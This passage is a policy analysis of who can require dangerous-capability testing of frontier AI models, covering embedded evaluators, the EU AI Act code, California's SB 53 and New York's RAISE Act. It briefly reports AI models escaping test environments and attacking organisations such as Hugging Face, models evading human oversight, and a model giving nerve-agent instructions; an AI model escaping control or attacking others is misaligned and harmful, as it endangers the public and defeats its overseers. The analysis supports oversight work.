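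A week earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information. Testers later found that the model would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents. Voluntary testing most helps companies that already want help, and it cannot cover a company that does not ask for it.

Even a company that normally cooperates can decide that a model doesn't need outside testing, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.1. The decision was probably right, but Anthropic's government partners did not get to make it.

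In the United States, the equivalent body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In October 2025, Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, was still asking Congress to give CAISI formal legal authority and perhaps to create a testing regime, so CAISI probably could not require a test at that time. More than a year later, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a new law to make testing compulsory, which suggests that little had changed.

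Unlike METR, a government tester with legal powers could require a test that the company did not want to run. It could probably also draw on secret knowledge about weapons that neither METR nor an ordinary company employee is allowed to see. It would need specialists who understand frontier models, and many of them already work for developers or for groups like METR. The institutes and METR also overlap somewhat as sources of advice, because METR is working with the British institute, belongs to the American institute's consortium and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

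### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. McCandlish said METR's investigation was separate from this plan and had begun well before it, but showed why such evaluators were a good idea. Anthropic linked the plan to its call for an industry-wide slowdown. thezvi concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic would accept the evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps only if its competitors did too.

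An embedded evaluator would remove much of the delay. In the hypothetical case of Model D, an evaluator who could read the company's messages and test logs could have asked about the jump in the virology score the same afternoon. METR would have learned of the jump only if Anthropic had included it in the evidence for a review.

The evaluator would still need some way to respond if the officer refused to order more tests. Without formal power, the evaluator could complain to the board or the public, but might have to leave out the confidential score that made the complaint convincing. Working beside the staff could also weaken the evaluator's independence over time. An evaluator who spends a year in the office is likely to make friends there, and the ban on close personal relationships between external reviewers and Anthropic's staff covers family, romantic partners and people who share a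 home, but not friends.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger powers on 30 November. His proposed law would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run compulsory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or a commercial release. Embedded evaluators would check whether the company's safety practices were adequate. These measures would give outsiders the power to demand tests, which Anthropic took away from its own officer in February, and the power to stop releases, which the officer never held alone.

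Until such a law passes, Anthropic decides how much its evaluators can see and whether to act on what they find. It could write some of the proposed powers into its own policy now, for example by promising to run any test that an embedded evaluator requests in writing or to publish its reason for refusing.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve its security and alignment work, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reported that no security incident or specific fear of one had prompted the delay. No outside reviewer had the power to require it. Senior managers changed the schedule because they decided the next model needed stronger protection, and they could do this much faster than a reviewer could have persuaded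 them to.

### Speed and early action

The delay illustrates what insiders can do best, which is to act quickly. During the 11 weeks of METR's investigation, Anthropic finished training at least one more internal model and probably two. By the time METR published, its analysis of the models of 15 July was almost four months old. The full assessment that the officer could once order was supposed to take about a month and could begin as soon as a result looked odd.

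An insider can also act on evidence that would not persuade an outsider, such as a worried remark from an engineer. METR has to explain itself in public and would damage its reputation if it repeatedly raised alarms based on office conversations, so it is right to be careful, even though this slows it down.

Access also depends on a reviewer knowing what to ask for. METR made useful requests, including for the effective compute figures in 2025 and the scores of unreleased models in 2026, but it could not have asked about an experiment it had never heard of. Senior insiders hear about many such experiments without having to ask.

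Still, Anthropic's staff had all these advantages during the past year and, by the company's own account, recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Some of them probably saw it in their own work, since they said in surveys that AI made them several times as productive. The evidence was scattered across the company, and nobody put it together publicly until November.

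## Does any law say who must be able to order the tests?

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires an AI developer to give a named person the power to order full dangerous-capability tests. The EU comes closest. Its code of practice requires a full assessment before a powerful model goes on sale, and encourages companies to put risk assessment under an executive who does not also run research or products. California and New York mostly require large developers to publish their own rules and follow them.

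| Text | Who must be able to order full tests? | What the company must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Nobody named, but a set process decides most cases | Assess fully before sale, after material changes, and usually every six months for its most capable models | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody named | Publish a framework of its own design and comply with it | $1 million per violation |
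| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody named, though a regulator can add rules | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### When the European code requires a full assessment

In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks", which include help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter was written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

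A full assessment under the code has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis includes evaluations with enough elicitation to match what the relevant attackers could achieve. The code suggests trials with people as one method but doesn't require them. Testers must also have enough time, which the drafters put at 20 business days or more for most risks, close to the month Anthropic used to allow.

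Every model needs this assessment before it goes on the EU market. The company must repeat it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Further training, new tools, longer thinking time and serious incidents can provide such grounds. If the company is deliberately changing a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. The exceptions are much the same as those OpenAI lists in its framework for legal compliance.

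The code would have required a full assessment in most of the cases that Anthropic's fixed conditions missed. The hypothetical Model B, with a threefold gain after four months, would have needed one simply because it was a new model for sale. An older model that received much better tools three months after its last tests would also have needed one if the tools materially changed what it could do. In both cases, staff can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

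Between full assessments, companies run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and must justify in their frameworks. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or access for a wider group of users.

Depending on the results of the lighter tests, monitoring after release and reports of incidents, the company must broaden its assessment, deepen it or run the full process. This is the code's nearest equivalent to the discretionary power that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer once had. But the code does not specify what score requires more testing or who decides. A company could give the decision to one officer, a committee or the team that built the model.

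### Models similar to ones already shown safe

Companies can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must normally have been through the full process, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The company then has to satisfy three conditions for each risk:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
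- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

If a model qualifies for the exemption on a risk, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company must still identify the risks and run the benchmarks before sale.

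Lightweight benchmarks are weak evidence for this comparison. An uplift trial with Claude Opus 4.5 found a gain in biology that the automated tests had barely detected. A company that relied only on the automated scores might have judged the biology risk unchanged. The code requires a wide safety margin for measurement errors, but nobody would have known how wide to make it without running the trial.

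A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without having completed the full process, if the company knows the model well and has no other reason to doubt its safety.

The exemption would not have covered the hypothetical Model D, because a 25-point jump in a virology score is hard to dismiss as a negligible error. The company would have had to investigate before selling the model in Europe, even if the officer suspected that the test questions had leaked.

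### Who is responsible inside the company

Samwald and colleagues divided responsibility for risk into four parts, much as banks do. Someone must oversee the process, someone must manage the risks, someone must support and monitor that work, and someone must check that it is adequate. Companies can arrange this to suit their own structure. But the code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

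| Responsibility | Who holds it under the suggested arrangement |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, reporting to the board |

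The third row describes a job similar to the RSO's, but with the independence that Anthropic's version lacked. Anthropic's two known RSOs were senior technical executives, so they would probably not qualify. Anthropic may have given the European duty to someone else, and it can also comply in another way.

The code gives even the suggested executive a responsibility but no explicit power to make the company run the tests they ask for. It does require the company to provide suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which would make it awkward to refuse a request for tests.

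The code does help with decisions that would otherwise leave no trace, because companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. A refusal to order deeper tests after an alarming score should count as a key decision, but a company could argue that a routine refusal does not.

### When outsiders must test the model

The code requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal ones, except for similarly safe models and for companies that searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Those companies must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

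An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through management. It must also get adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This goes further than Anthropic's own policy, which requires a review of the company's reasoning only in narrow circumstances. But the company still selects the evaluators, and they have no power under the code to order additional tests.

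Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, treats outside testing as a legal duty. She told journalists in Lisbon that companies with very capable models have to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act is less specific than the code. It requires evaluation and adversarial testing, and a recital mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". A company that has not signed the code might therefore argue that good internal tests are enough.

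### Signatures and the first investigations

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It must still obey the Act, but has to show compliance in some other way.

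The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, a 3% fine would be $600 million.

The power to run evaluations matters most here, because the European Commission can use it even when the developer doesn't want a test. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and this access can match or exceed what employees have. It can make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before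 opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

So far the Commission has mainly requested information. In late August it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some of the requests covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then conduct its own evaluation of a model.

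The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn, after their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. By early December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

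The cases may determine how early in a model's life the law applies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that legal experts questioned whether the Act covered the two companies' incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader theory, that the escapes could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

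Under the official's version, a company could skip tests on a model that only its staff use, and the Act would begin to matter only after the model had done damage elsewhere. Signatories of the code have promised more, because they agreed to assess risks throughout development. A court may have to decide whether the Commission can punish a breach of that promise before a model reaches the market.

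Enforcement also depends on having people who can interpret the evidence. In a 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They praised the existing staff but thought there were too few of them and that nobody was responsible for monitoring frontier AI. The Commission has since added a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

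### California's SB 53

California took a lighter approach with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, and comply with it.

The framework must describe the company's approach to several subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, how it reviews its assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and the governance practices that make sure staff follow the process. The company must update the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

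None of this requires a company to govern itself in a particular way. It could give one officer sole power to order tests, or require a unanimous vote of ten executives, and satisfy the disclosure rule by describing either arrangement. The rules on outside evaluators also require only disclosure. The company must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and when it releases a model it must summarise its own assessments and how far outsiders were involved. A company that used no outsiders could presumably comply by saying so.

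SB 53 is more demanding about internal use, which many voluntary frameworks neglected. A company's framework must cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists this among the law's core requirements. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests, so outsiders wouldn't learn if a summary described only a few automated tests.

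The whistleblower rules may do more for testing than the disclosure rules. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and update officers and directors every quarter.

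To be protected under this law, the evaluator who worried about Model D would have needed reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, but would not have had to show that the officer broke a rule. A single surprising score might not be enough, and the missing tests were meant to find out whether such a danger existed. The law also doesn't protect contractors, who do much of the work in trials such as Anthropic's.

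### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments brought it closer to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and much lower penalties than the legislature first passed.

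Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to Davis Polk. The framework must cover roughly the same topics as California's, including internal governance, outside assessors and internal use. Developers must also file disclosures and report safety incidents to the state, generally within 72 hours. The act seems to leave whistleblower protection to New York's general employment law, so a safety researcher there may have less tailored protection than one in California.

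New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's law has no equivalent office that can add detail to the duties it imposes.

That department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer. It could similarly try to require each large AI developer to name a person responsible for dangerous-capability testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad, but the act's duties concern disclosure and following a framework. A developer would probably argue that requiring a testing officer goes beyond those duties.

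### How a published promise becomes enforceable

A company that ignores a purely voluntary policy risks embarrassment, but if it breaks a promise in its SB 53 framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, even though no law required that particular promise. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how the company is following its framework.

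The state can enforce a rule in a company's framework much more easily than a grant of discretion. Suppose a company had copied both parts of Anthropic's old policy into its California framework. If staff skipped the full tests after a fourfold gain in Effective Compute, the state could point to the number and the missing report. But the state would have nothing to enforce if the officer chose not to order optional tests, because the company promised only that the officer "may" order them.

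The law therefore gives companies a reason to prefer phrases such as "significantly more capable" to fixed numbers. Companies can also keep their stronger promises out of the legal document. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate framework for legal compliance, and the attorney general may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the company's other framework.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation that a developer had violated SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal by itself over a long period.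 It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The dispute was partly about testing. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes to conclude that the model lacked this capability. If an official had been able to insist on better evidence before the launch, the company would have had a stronger answer. Instead, the argument depended on how to read one sentence. The complaint does not appear to have led to a penalty. Three months later OpenAI published its separate framework for legal compliance, though the complaint may not have been the reason.

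California filed its first major lawsuit in this area on 16 November, suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, companies may decide that skipping a test is legally risky even when their own frameworks allow it.

SB 53's penalties alone are unlikely to persuade developers to run full tests. If a full round of tests cost $5 million (an invented figure), a company that skipped it and paid the $1 million maximum for one violation would save $4 million. The publicity and the risk of further lawsuits would probably worry the company more.

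### Proposals to move the power outside the company

Several proposals would not leave the decision to the company. Dario Amodei's plan for a new law includes compulsory outside tests, a government power to block training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. An earlier bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put forward in September 2025, would create a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI and forbid developers to deploy a model without taking part. After the Hugging Face attack, other US lawmakers proposed a "kill switch", which Soares described as the option to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk.

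An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised, called on the European Commission to use its existing powers by following its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to independently verify claims about computing power and test results.

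That is the best argument for giving an outside body the power to order tests. A company's own officer can be overruled, replaced or wrong, and a voluntary evaluator can't test the models of a company that doesn't invite it. Compulsory tests would also help a careful company, because its competitors would face the same delay. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for weakening its policy in February, so its chief executive is at least consistent in asking for rules that bind everyone.

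David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics who make this charge usually argue that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. A high threshold would partly address this concern by exempting smaller companies. California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the European code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under their chapter. But a threshold does not help a new competitor that grows past it, and the established companies would have more influence over how regulators define a good test.

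Another practical objection is that government reviews could struggle to keep pace with releases. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 within 57 days in the summer of 2026. If each model had needed a 60-day government review starting on the day its card was published, all three reviews would have overlapped briefly, for one company alone. Regulators could limit full reviews to models that advance the frontier, but an official would then have to decide which ones do, with less inside knowledge than the RSO had.

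Errors in that judgement matter more if the power extends to blocking training, because a company could lose its lead if a training run is stopped by mistake, whereas an unnecessary test would delay it by weeks. Supporters reply that some dangers now appear before release, as in the Hugging Face attack, so a power that applies only from launch comes too late. They seem right about the most capable models, though a law would need to set clear grounds for an order and provide a quick appeal.

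The politics are uncertain in both the US and the EU. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen that dispute.
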